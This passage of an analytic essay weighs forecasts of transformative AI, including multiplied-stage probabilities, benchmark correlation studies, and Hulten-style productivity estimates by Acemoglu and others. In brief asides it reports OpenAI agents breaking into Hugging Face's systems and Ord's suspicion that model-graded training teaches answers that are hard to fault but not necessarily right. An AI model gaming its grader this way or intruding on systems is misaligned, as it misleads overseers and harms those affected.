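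| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
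| AI itself causes no decisive delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

Several of these figures combine other estimates. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe conflict at 40% and the chance that it would delay AGI past the deadline at about 75%, so the chance that war doesn't derail AGI is roughly 70%. For learning, they point out that people acquire most skills by trial and error. An AI chef that refines its technique after each soufflé cannot bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a human can. If AGI had to learn every trade this way, it would need decades of training and miss the deadline.

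The lowest figure, 16%, concerns running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that AI with the computing needs of a human brain would cost about $1 million an hour on the chips of 2023. The cost would have to fall by about five orders of magnitude. They expected better hardware to provide no more than two of these within 15 years, so more efficient software would have to provide the rest. Even if the other nine steps were certain, the total would be only 16%, so anyone who thinks it is higher has to dispute this estimate. AI has advanced a great deal since the estimate was made, when GPT-4 was new, so the method is now more interesting than the individual numbers.

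### The multiple-stage fallacy

The usual objection to such calculations is that they commit the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His example was a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, an American election analyst. Silver described six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

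In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description of three errors people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. First, they don't condition each stage on the earlier ones, or they adjust their estimates too little when they do. Second, they overlook other routes to the outcome, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so listing more stages makes almost any outcome look unlikely. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% cannot get above 11% for ten stages combined.

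A forecaster who knows to condition can still give far too low an estimate if she adjusts too little. Under the strong common cause, AI has a 1.4% chance of crossing all ten thresholds. If she treats the thresholds as independent and raises 30% to the tenth power, she gets 6 in a million. If she conditions each threshold on the earlier ones, but each time moves only half as far from 30% as she should, she gets 0.07%, about a twentieth of the right answer.

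Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this objection and discuss Silver's forecast. They reply that their steps do not assume any particular kind of algorithm, which leaves room for other routes, and that their probabilities are explicitly conditional. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, already assumes that factories and power stations are built much faster than they are today, and would be substantially lower without that assumption. They offer the 41% for 2100 as evidence that the framework can produce a high number and is not a trick.

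It is hard to tell whether they adjusted far enough, and the 2100 figure doesn't help much, because nearly every step is easier with another 57 years. The estimate for at least one step looks doubtful. They derive a 10% chance of a severe depression over 20 years from American history, and use the same figure for a world on the way to transformative AGI. In that world, cheap AI would already be doing much profitable work before 2043, so the historical rate is probably too high.

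Conditioning on progress can also lower the probability of further progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that war becomes more likely as AGI approaches, because a rival power might attack before its own position collapses. They also expect stricter regulation, because people who felt their jobs were unsafe would demand it. If they are right, crossing moderate thresholds could also create obstacles to crossing others. For example, a country where AI has just taken over customer service and accounting might restrict its use in medicine. Such reactions would partly offset the effect of a common cause such as cheaper computing.

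jefftk defends multiplication as a general tool. Yudkowsky had used one of his posts, which estimated the chance that people frozen after death could be revived, as an especially bad case of the fallacy. jefftk answers that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He admits that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and update fully on them. But he thinks that two alleged failures are too few to condemn a method, and he points out that companies use it with decent results to predict how many people will pass through every stage of a process and become customers.

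That comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because a company can count how many people pass each stage, while nobody has yet seen what happens to chip production once AGI algorithms exist. Still, jefftk is right that nobody has a proper record of how such forecasts perform. The fallacy is a reason to check each conditional probability, but it does not show that the overall probability must be too low.

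Arguments that list many sufficient routes can go wrong in the opposite direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that slightly overestimating the chance of each of many routes makes the total far too high. Suppose ten routes exclude one another and each has a true chance of 3%. The outcome then has a 30% chance, but someone who puts each route at 6% will get 60%. According to the post, people rarely do this sum openly and instead just call the case "disjunctive", leaving the overestimate unstated.

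The argument from many modest advances is at least as sensitive to such errors. If each of the ten independent thresholds has a 20% chance instead of 30%, the chance of crossing seven or more falls from 1.1% to 0.09%. With a common cause, lowering the 75% and 15% to 50% and 10% also reduces the average from 30% to 20%, and the chance of crossing seven or more falls from 19.4% to 4.3%. In both cases, a forecaster whose estimates for every threshold are 50% too high would overstate the chance of crossing seven or more by more than fourfold.

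### Which of the ten steps are necessary

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to set any step they consider unnecessary to 100%. Where several steps are so closely linked that they happen together, they suggest keeping the least likely and setting the others to 100%. Removing the step on robots raises the total from 0.4% to 0.7%. Also removing the steps on faster learning and on chips and power raises it to 3.6%. So their conclusion that transformative AGI by 2043 is improbable still holds without these three steps, if the 16% for running costs is about right.

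Whether a step is necessary depends on the outcome. AI that does nearly all valuable work would need robots almost by definition, since much of that work is physical. It would also need low running costs, because most human labour costs less than $25 an hour. It is less clear that it would need to learn faster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves describe ways around this, such as having many copies of an AI practise at once and share what they learn, but think these are unlikely to work well enough in time.

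Most of the technical steps can be partly achieved and still contribute to a large aggregate effect. If robots remain clumsy, AI can still take over office work. If an AI system costs $60 an hour to run, it is too expensive to replace a shop assistant but cheap compared with a surgeon or a patent lawyer. If chip production grows more slowly than expected, fewer people can use AI at once. Multiplying the ten probabilities counts these partial successes as failures.

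Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe many of these partial successes, including vehicles that automate every driving job, warehouses with almost no human workers, language models that read and write as well as people do, and AI as intelligent as a human but too expensive for wide use. They say that none of these would "individually" qualify as transformative AGI. They don't estimate the combined effect of several, which is what the argument from many modest advances is about. They also expect "stunning advancements" in AI by 2043, so a large combined effect is compatible with their 0.4% estimate for transformative AGI by then.

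The contest's bar is also higher than Karnofsky's. It requires AI to do nearly all valuable work cheaply, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that "Even half would not count." Karnofsky's jobs-based description requires only that AI do work that accounts for most jobs or more than half of all wages. An AI industry that did 60% of the world's work at the same cost as human workers could therefore be transformative in his sense and still fail the contest's test. We can infer little from the 0.4% about how likely that outcome is.

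The five steps about regulation, delay, war, pandemics and depression are different because each describes an event that could hold back many thresholds at once. When Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. Six experienced forecasters had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended to 36% over fifteen years. Such a war could delay every advance that needed newer chips, whether in medicine, law or transport. By their figures, the chance that none of the five events derails progress is 38%.

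That 38% cannot simply replace the 25% chance of fast progress in the ten-threshold calculation, because it is the chance of avoiding a delay long enough to push transformative AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive, if at all, near the end of the period, when even a short delay could make it miss that date. Many moderate thresholds would come earlier. A war in 2038 might stop AI from doing nearly all human work by 2043, but it would not necessarily undo what AI had achieved by 2037.

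## Whether AI abilities arrive together

With ten thresholds that each had a 30% chance of being crossed, the chance of crossing at least seven was 1.1% if they were independent and 19.4% if they shared a strong common cause. Which figure is closer to the truth depends partly on whether AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Researchers have data on this because developers test many models on the same *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

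### One number for many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how about 15 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks give the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Pairs from the same field, such as two mathematics tests, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different fields 0.68. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

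Results like these are the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which condenses 39 benchmarks into a single number for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives the score to expect from a model with a given index value. Such a curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*)))

where *C* is the model's index value, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of the curve. A model whose index equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the curve is steep, a small rise in the index takes models from failing most of the problems to solving most of them.

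The index is built on the assumption that one scale is enough, so citing its rise as proof that all fields advance together would be circular. The evidence is instead how well a single number per model predicts that model's individual scores. If abilities were unrelated, it would predict them badly, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it predicts them very well.

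Factor analysis and the related method of principal component analysis test the same idea without fixing the scale in advance. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. If that sum explains nearly all of the variation, the models differ mainly in how good they are overall. Psychologists have analyzed human test scores this way for over a century, and typically find that one component explains 40–60% of the variation between people.

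For AI models the share is usually higher. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. One component explained 90% of the variance among the 19 models that had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming exercises and graduate-level science. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% with more models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, though up to three components were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac.

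| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share explained by one factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the effect of release date | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 77% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% |
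| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | ECI benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | About half |

The analyses differ in method as well as data, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but the lowest comes from what is probably the most varied set of tests, which includes video games, computer-aided design and office work as well as examinations. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which I would expect to make the benchmarks agree more, if anything. The common factor seems likely to weaken as the range of tests widens, and a list of thresholds that matter to society would cover a wider range than any of these sets of tests.

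### Growing up and being clever

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes only from models improving over time. Among children aged four to eighteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost any test. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks whose results span many years therefore show higher correlations.

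Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores against release dates, then analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the differences in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he removed it, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of the remaining differences explained by one component was 77%, down from 90% in the original scores. So a model that was surprisingly good at mathematics for its release date was usually surprisingly good at programming too.

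It isn't obvious which of these two figures suits the argument from many modest advances. The premise about timing requires abilities to rise in the same years, and that is the trend Krakauer removed. But any two things that rise over the same period will correlate, whether or not they share a cause. The figure with the trend removed is better evidence of a shared cause, but it compares stronger and weaker models of the same period. The common cause in the ten-threshold calculation was the speed of the whole industry, and measuring its effect would require many histories of AI, some fast and some slow, when there is only one. The benchmark studies make independence very implausible, but a forecaster cannot use them to choose a row of the common-cause table.

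Krakauer also argues that the common factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months and 64% after that, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. This evidence is thin. The three periods contain eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the last figure is too uncertain to confirm a second factor. With four models, one component must explain at least a third of the variance regardless of the scores. Scores on some of the tests were also close to the maximum by then, so there was little but noise left to explain. When he added models one at a time instead of splitting them into periods, the component's share stayed above 90%.

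His other evidence for specialisation should also be given less weight. After he subtracted the common factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common factor, so the remainders of a model's scores must add up to about zero. If the remainders are also similar in size across benchmarks, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, even if no model specialises in anything. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming exercises (0.53), which suggests at least two clusters of ability beneath the general one.

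### Why scores rise together

The simplest explanation for AI abilities arriving together is that they belong to the same model. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, and the same training run improves its chemistry, French and Python. More computing power allows a larger run, which improves the model in every subject in the collection. Rival developers also use similar designs and overlapping text, so their models tend to have similar strengths.

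Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why AI abilities might improve together. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Past AI systems have fit both accounts. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, while early language models beat specialised programs on many language tasks without special preparation.

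Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI found only one hint of which world we are in, a weak second component in its data. The five models at one end of it, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but comparatively poor at understanding video and at advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, and at the time this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI counts the pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, and that assessment is probably right because the component is barely distinguishable from chance.

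Which thresholds AI will cross depends on which of the two worlds we are in. In the deep world, AI would improve at diagnosing sick parrots even if no developer had ever thought about parrots. In the contingent world, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for," and abilities with few customers would lag. But most abilities that would matter to an economy have plenty of potential customers. If developers keep investing in all of them, AI could cross many thresholds in the same period even in the contingent world, with investment as the common cause.

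Even a perfect common factor would not make abilities arrive at the same time. In the formula behind the ECI, AI passes each benchmark when the index reaches that benchmark's difficulty, so it passes the easier ones first. Suppose, for illustration, that ten thresholds have difficulties five points apart. If the index rises by 5 points a year, AI crosses the tenth threshold nine years after the first. At 10 points a year the gap is four and a half years, and at 20 it is a little over two. Benchmark correlations don't show how widely the difficulties of real thresholds are spread, and that spread affects the gap as much as the speed of progress does.

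### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmark researchers need tasks that they can run many times and score cheaply, such as questions with known answers or programs that must pass a set of tests. None of the benchmarks that weigh most in either of Epoch AI's two components involves a robot or work at a laboratory bench. Developers also optimise their models for popular benchmarks, as Krakauer notes. The high correlations therefore describe a selected group of abilities and probably overstate how closely all abilities move together.

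*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists "Assuming capabilities arrive together" as the eleventh of 14 errors that Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, often sees in forecasts of AGI. In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that ten years ago people would have expected any system that could prove new mathematical results at an expert level to be able to run a café. By July 2026, when he gave the interview, AI could do the mathematics but could not run a café or even a vending machine profitably.

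Ord attributes much of this gap to how developers train reasoning models. They have a model attempt a problem many times, check each answer automatically, and adjust the model to make answers like the correct ones more likely. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. On the AIME, an American mathematics contest, models went from a couple of percent to almost full marks between late 2024 and the end of 2025. A café's profit can eventually be checked too, but a model learning this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first. For most work, he sees no comparable account of how AI would reach superhuman skill.

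The events of 2026 mostly fit this pattern. Two examples are a mathematical proof and a computer break-in, which both have fairly clear tests of success. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how to place points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had thought that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, but the model found one using ideas from a branch of mathematics that nobody had connected with the problem. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

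The evidence on messier work is much cruder. Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose models organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy tasks, and says models still struggle with complex real-world work.

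These results can't be used to rank the fields, because a contest score, a disproved conjecture, a break-in and a café's accounts share no unit. Even comparing two percentages can mislead. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 34 percentage points a year on competition mathematics and by 9 on general knowledge, but the models already did well on general knowledge and had less room to improve. The benchmark collections have no comparable figures for robots or laboratory work.

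Ord also warns against treating one ability as a sign that the rest are close. Computers mastered chess without understanding English, though people once thought a machine that could master chess could do everything else. Something similar happened with Go, and later with fluent language. He expects the same within professions. Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and AI has not yet shown that it can choose the interesting questions or invent a new branch of the subject. Radiologists spend less than half their time reading scans. An AI system could learn to do the task that outsiders associate with a job and still leave most of the job undone.

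Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, makes a reasonable case on the other side. Skill at well-defined tasks might carry over to messy ones once it is high enough. Developers could also pay people to grade work that computers cannot check, and Wiblin has seen estimates that this might only double the cost of a training run. Ord agrees that both are possible. He has seen some carry-over, such as models that learn from mathematics to stop and check their reasoning, but he isn't sure there is much more. Developers already use one model to grade another's answers where no automatic check exists. Ord suspects that this partly teaches models to write answers that are hard to fault but not necessarily right.

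The disagreement is about how much of the gap between checkable and messy work will persist, which greatly affects the ten-threshold calculation. Suppose five of the ten thresholds involve checkable work and five do not, and each group has its own common cause, as strong as the one in the earlier calculation but independent of the other group's. Each threshold still has a 30% chance of being crossed, but the chance of crossing at least seven falls from 19.4% to 6.7%. The chance of crossing at least four of the five checkable thresholds is still 16%, compared with 3% if those five were independent.

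Both groups depend on chips and investment, so the two causes are probably not independent. On these illustrative numbers, the answer for a mixed list should therefore lie between 6.7% and 19.4%. I think the evidence supports joint arrival fairly well for a list of coding, mathematical and similar thresholds, but much less well for one that also includes work in cafés and on building sites.

### What forecasters expect

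Surveys have asked AI researchers about an extreme form of joint arrival. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of people who had presented work at leading AI conferences. According to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, they asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median answer in the 2023 survey was 2047, but it was 2116 when the question was about machines that could do every occupation.

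These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation as soon as they can do every task. Yet the researchers put the milestone for tasks 24 years after the survey and the one for occupations 93 years after it, nearly four times as far away. By comparison, the forecasts for tasks became only about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to Forethought.

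One possible explanation is that researchers pictured a single very capable machine when they thought about "every task", but thought of nurses, plumbers and judges, and the difficulty of replacing each of them, when they considered "every occupation". Some may also have thought that a job involves more than its listed tasks. But this can hardly explain a gap of seven decades between the two dates, and it would be a mistake to treat either date as settled expert opinion.

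The gap is a particular problem for forecasters who want to add up thresholds, because they must first choose a unit. A forecaster who lists tasks could conclude from this survey that machines will be able to do all of them by the middle of the century, while one who lists occupations could conclude that this will take until the next century. Dividing the same work differently should not change when machines can do it. Forecasters should therefore estimate the thresholds in both units and treat any large difference as a sign that they do not yet have a usable forecast.

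The answers to both questions also depend on when AI reaches the last item on the list, while the argument from many modest advances requires only a large share of the items. If AI crossed nine of ten thresholds by 2032 and the tenth in 2090, the right answer to a question about "every" threshold would be 2090, 58 years after most of the effect had begun. Other well-known forecasts have the same limitation. Forethought reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster known for expecting rapid progress, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050. A late date in that range could mean slow progress on all tasks or fast progress on all but a few, which would have very different implications for the argument.

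A more useful survey would have researchers estimate how many thresholds on a fixed list of, say, forty moderate ones AI will cross by 2035. They would then estimate how that number would change if AI crossed five particular thresholds by 2030. The second estimate would measure the link between thresholds directly, so forecasters would not have to infer it from benchmark scores.

### How wide a window counts as "together"

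The premise that AI abilities arrive together is trivially true if the period is long enough. Someone who needs twenty abilities but counts only ten in five years can look at ten years instead, so anyone testing the premise has to fix the period before counting.

The period within which abilities count as arriving together can't be very narrow, because it is hard to say exactly when AI crosses most thresholds. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see from the valley that they will climb into it, but once the mist starts to thicken around them, they can't say exactly when they entered. He notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counted as AGI, while he would set the bar somewhat higher. Smaller thresholds have this problem too. If observers disagree by three years about when AI became as good as a professional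 translator, it makes little sense to ask whether AI crossed another threshold in the same year.

The window for judging whether AI abilities arrive together should be wider when measuring their use than when measuring the abilities themselves. Ord told 80,000 Hours that even an extremely intelligent AI system might start out like a brilliant graduate in an entry-level job, because some skills come only from experience of a particular workplace or of rare events such as a recession. He guessed that reaching senior-level performance could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Thousands of copies could shorten this by pooling what they learn, but they would still have to wait for rare events to happen. Two abilities that arrive in the same year could therefore begin to affect the economy almost two decades apart.

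The larger the total effect of AI gains, the longer the period they can be spread over and still amount to a transformation. Ten gains of 3% raise output by 34% whether they come in one year or fifty, provided that the early ones last. Over five years, that adds about 6% a year to growth, and over ten years about 3%. Over fifty years it adds 0.6% a year, which economists might struggle to separate from the effects of other changes. On Ayres's dates, the first industrial revolution took about eighty years. If AI multiplied output by ten over the same length of time, it would add only 2.9% a year, but later historians would presumably still call that a revolution.

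For gains of the size discussed so far, ten years seems a sensible window. If people disagree by two or three years about when AI crossed a threshold, the crossing will usually still fall inside the window, and a 34% gain spread over only ten years would show up clearly in the growth figures. By Ord's estimate, ten years would still miss some of the slowest uses, so a forecaster who cares mainly about jobs may want to use twenty years, over which the same 34% adds about 1.5% a year.

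## When the effects simply add up

If AI systems cross many moderate thresholds within ten years, the total effect depends on how the gains combine. In the simplest case, each advance makes some part of the economy cheaper to run, and the savings add up. Economists have a standard rule for this case, and several have used it to estimate AI's effect on productivity.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the rule in 1978. It concerns *total factor productivity*, which is how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. For small improvements, the gain in total productivity is the sum of each activity's own gain, weighted by that activity's share of the economy:

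total gain ≈ *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ

where *s* is an activity's share and *g* is its percentage improvement. If baking makes up 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1%.

The rule works because, in an efficient economy, an extra unit of a resource, such as an hour of labour, is worth the same in every use. Otherwise someone would profit by moving it. If better ovens save bakers a thousand hours, those hours add about the same value whether they go into more bread or into haircuts, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that, to a first approximation, supply chains and the ease of swapping one input for another make no difference either.

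The theorem assumes that firms compete and take prices as given, that doubling all inputs doubles output, that the economy is efficient, and that the amounts of labour and capital stay fixed. It also assumes that improvements are small, because after large ones the steps that have not improved can hold back the rest.

Fogel's social saving is essentially the same calculation, and it probably underestimated the benefit of the railways because the economy was not efficient. AI could also be worth more than the sum of its separate effects if it helped undersized firms expand.

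The assumption that labour and capital are fixed matters even more for AI. A system could meet Karnofsky's jobs-based description of transformative AI while costing as much as human workers. There would then be no saving, so the gain in the formula would be zero. Its benefit would come from running more and more copies, as if the workforce had grown. A small total from Hulten's theorem therefore does not rule out this kind of transformation.

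### Twenty cheaper groups of tasks

Suppose AI improves twenty separate groups of tasks over ten years. Each group accounts for 2% of the economy's costs, and AI makes each one 30% cheaper. Each advance is then worth 2% × 30% = 0.6%, and the twenty together are worth 12%, or about 1.1% a year.

A 12% gain would be large by ordinary standards. According to Anthropic, American total factor productivity has tended to grow by less than 1% a year since the early 2000s, so these twenty advances would more than double its growth, though none would attract much attention by itself. But the gain would be far from an industrial revolution. Even if growth of 1.1% a year could continue indefinitely, output would take about sixty years to double.

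Growth of this kind could not continue indefinitely by spreading to new tasks, because the shares of all tasks add up to 100%, and the twenty groups already cover 40% of the economy. If AI made every task 30% cheaper, the total saving would be 30%. An advance worth 3%, like each of the ten in the opening example, has to take 30% off a tenth of all costs, so ten such advances would cover the whole economy. Multiplying output by ten with the same labour and capital would require costs to fall by 90% on average, which modest savings on separate tasks cannot achieve, however many there are.

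### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) applied Hulten's theorem to the American economy over ten years. He needed the share of the economy that AI would affect and the average cost saving there, and he calculated each from two other quantities.

Acemoglu first estimated how much work AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had asked the language model GPT-4 to judge 19,265 tasks from a database of American occupations. Acemoglu kept the tasks in which AI could affect more than half of the activities, and weighted occupations by their total wages. These tasks made up 20% of the economy.

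Firms will not automate every task that AI can do, because automation sometimes costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision (software that interprets images) would be worth automating. Acemoglu applied their figure to every kind of AI, which he admits is a significant step. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

To estimate the saving on each task, he averaged the results of two experiments. In one, people with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. In the other, customer-service workers with an AI assistant resolved enquiries 14% faster. He treated the average, 27%, as a saving in labour costs. Labour makes up only 53.5% of costs in the relevant industries, so the saving in total costs on each task is 14.4%.

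The result is 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because both experiments tested work that is easy for AI to learn. He classed about 27% of the exposed tasks as hard, meaning they lack a clear measure of success, and assumed a labour saving of only 7% on them. That reduced the total to 0.53%. He also estimated the effect on national income, which is larger because firms would invest more. With the 0.66% figure, income rises by 1.16% if capital grows in proportion to productivity, and by up to 1.56% if firms invest as they did in earlier waves of automation.

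Acemoglu's formula multiplies the saving by the share of affected tasks, so tripling either one has the same effect. Yet he says that only a larger share would change his answer much, evidently because he thinks a large rise in the saving is less likely. He points out that robots saved about 30% of labour costs. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so 27% may well be too low for current systems. But the programmers METR studied in 2025 worked more slowly with AI.

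His estimate of exposure limits the total, however large the saving. If firms used AI for every exposed task and it did all the labour at no cost, the sum would be 20% × 53.5% = 10.7%, slightly less than the twenty cheaper groups of tasks would give.

### The same method with larger inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula and got about ten times as much. Their central estimate is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

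| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks worth giving to AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.1 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

The exposed share matters most, accounting for almost half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study that considered the abilities each job requires, while Eloundou and colleagues considered individual tasks. The share worth automating matters second most. Aghion and Bunel expected computing to become 22% cheaper each year, which would make AI worthwhile for about half of the exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu doubts that cheaper chips would help so much, since AI systems also need programmers and data.

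The larger inputs may not be compatible. The 40% saving comes from writing, customer service and programming, which all suit AI unusually well. A broad measure of exposure includes many tasks that suit AI less well, so the average saving across those tasks should be lower. Aghion and Bunel's central estimate is probably too high for the AI systems of 2024, though better systems could achieve it.

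They also estimated AI's effect from history. If AI raises productivity growth as much as information technology did in the United States around 2000, it will add 0.8 percentage points a year, and if it does as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3. The most optimistic inputs they considered for the formula give 1.24 points a year, or about 12% over the decade, which is almost exactly the total from the twenty groups of tasks.

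Anthropic's estimate is near the upper end too. It had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, which gave an average time saving of about 80%. If everyone used current models for all of these tasks within ten years, total factor productivity would grow by an extra 1.1% a year, and output per hour of work by 1.8%. These figures leave out the time people spend checking Claude's work after a conversation. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Anthropic later roughly halved its estimate after accounting for the tasks at which Claude fails.

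When savings are this large, the result also depends on whether they are measured as extra output per hour or as time saved. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies an exposed share of 19.9% by a productivity boost of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which gives about 20%. But a worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64% less time on each item, and using 64% in the same formula gives only 7%. The choice hardly matters for small improvements, since a 10% boost in output per hour is a 9% saving in time.

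### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Acemoglu's inputs cover the tasks AI could do, or seemed close to doing, when he wrote. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, objects that most of the future gain will come from tasks AI cannot yet do. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table leaves out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, which all seemed central by 2025, so a sum over the abilities of 2016 would have missed them. Erdil accepts Acemoglu's figure as a reasonable estimate for "LLMs, but better" (LLMs are large language models), but expects much more than that within ten years.

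This is a good objection to the 20%, and the progress of AI since 2024 has strengthened it. But a forecaster still has to weight each new ability by its share of the economy. AI's success at proving theorems surprised many people, yet mathematicians earn a tiny fraction of all wages. A system that did all their work for free would barely change the total, apart from any effect on research. A more mundane system that saved a tenth of the time nurses spend on records could easily be worth more.

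Adding more tasks doesn't help Erdil's case much if Acemoglu's other inputs stay the same. If AI learned to do another fifth of the economy's work, the total would rise from 0.66% to 1.3%. If it learned to do all the work, the total would be 3.3%, or 14.4% if firms also found AI worthwhile for every task. To get a much larger number, Erdil needs AI to make work far cheaper as well as to do more kinds of it. He may be right about both, but each claim needs its own evidence.

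Some future activities have no share today because nobody does them yet. For these, the forecaster has to estimate how much more people would value the activity than it costs. If people spent 2% of their income on personal AI tutors but would have been willing to pay 3%, the gain would be about 1% of income.

New activities can also do harm. Acemoglu cites an experiment in which students would have paid an average of $53 a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others did, but would have paid $19 a month for everyone they knew, themselves included, to leave. In a calculation he calls very speculative, manipulative uses of AI raise measured income by 2% while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. Someone adding up the revenue from new AI products would count such harmful uses as gains.

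### Savings counted twice

The twenty groups of tasks add up to 12% only because they are separate. Suppose instead that two AI tools each save 30% of the labour in the same group. If they save different hours, the total saving is 60%. If the second tool saves 30% of whatever work the first one leaves, it is 51%. If both save the same hours, it is only 30%. In general,

saving from both = saving from A + saving from B − saving they share

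If the twenty advances turned out to be ten pairs that saved the same hours, the total would be 6%.

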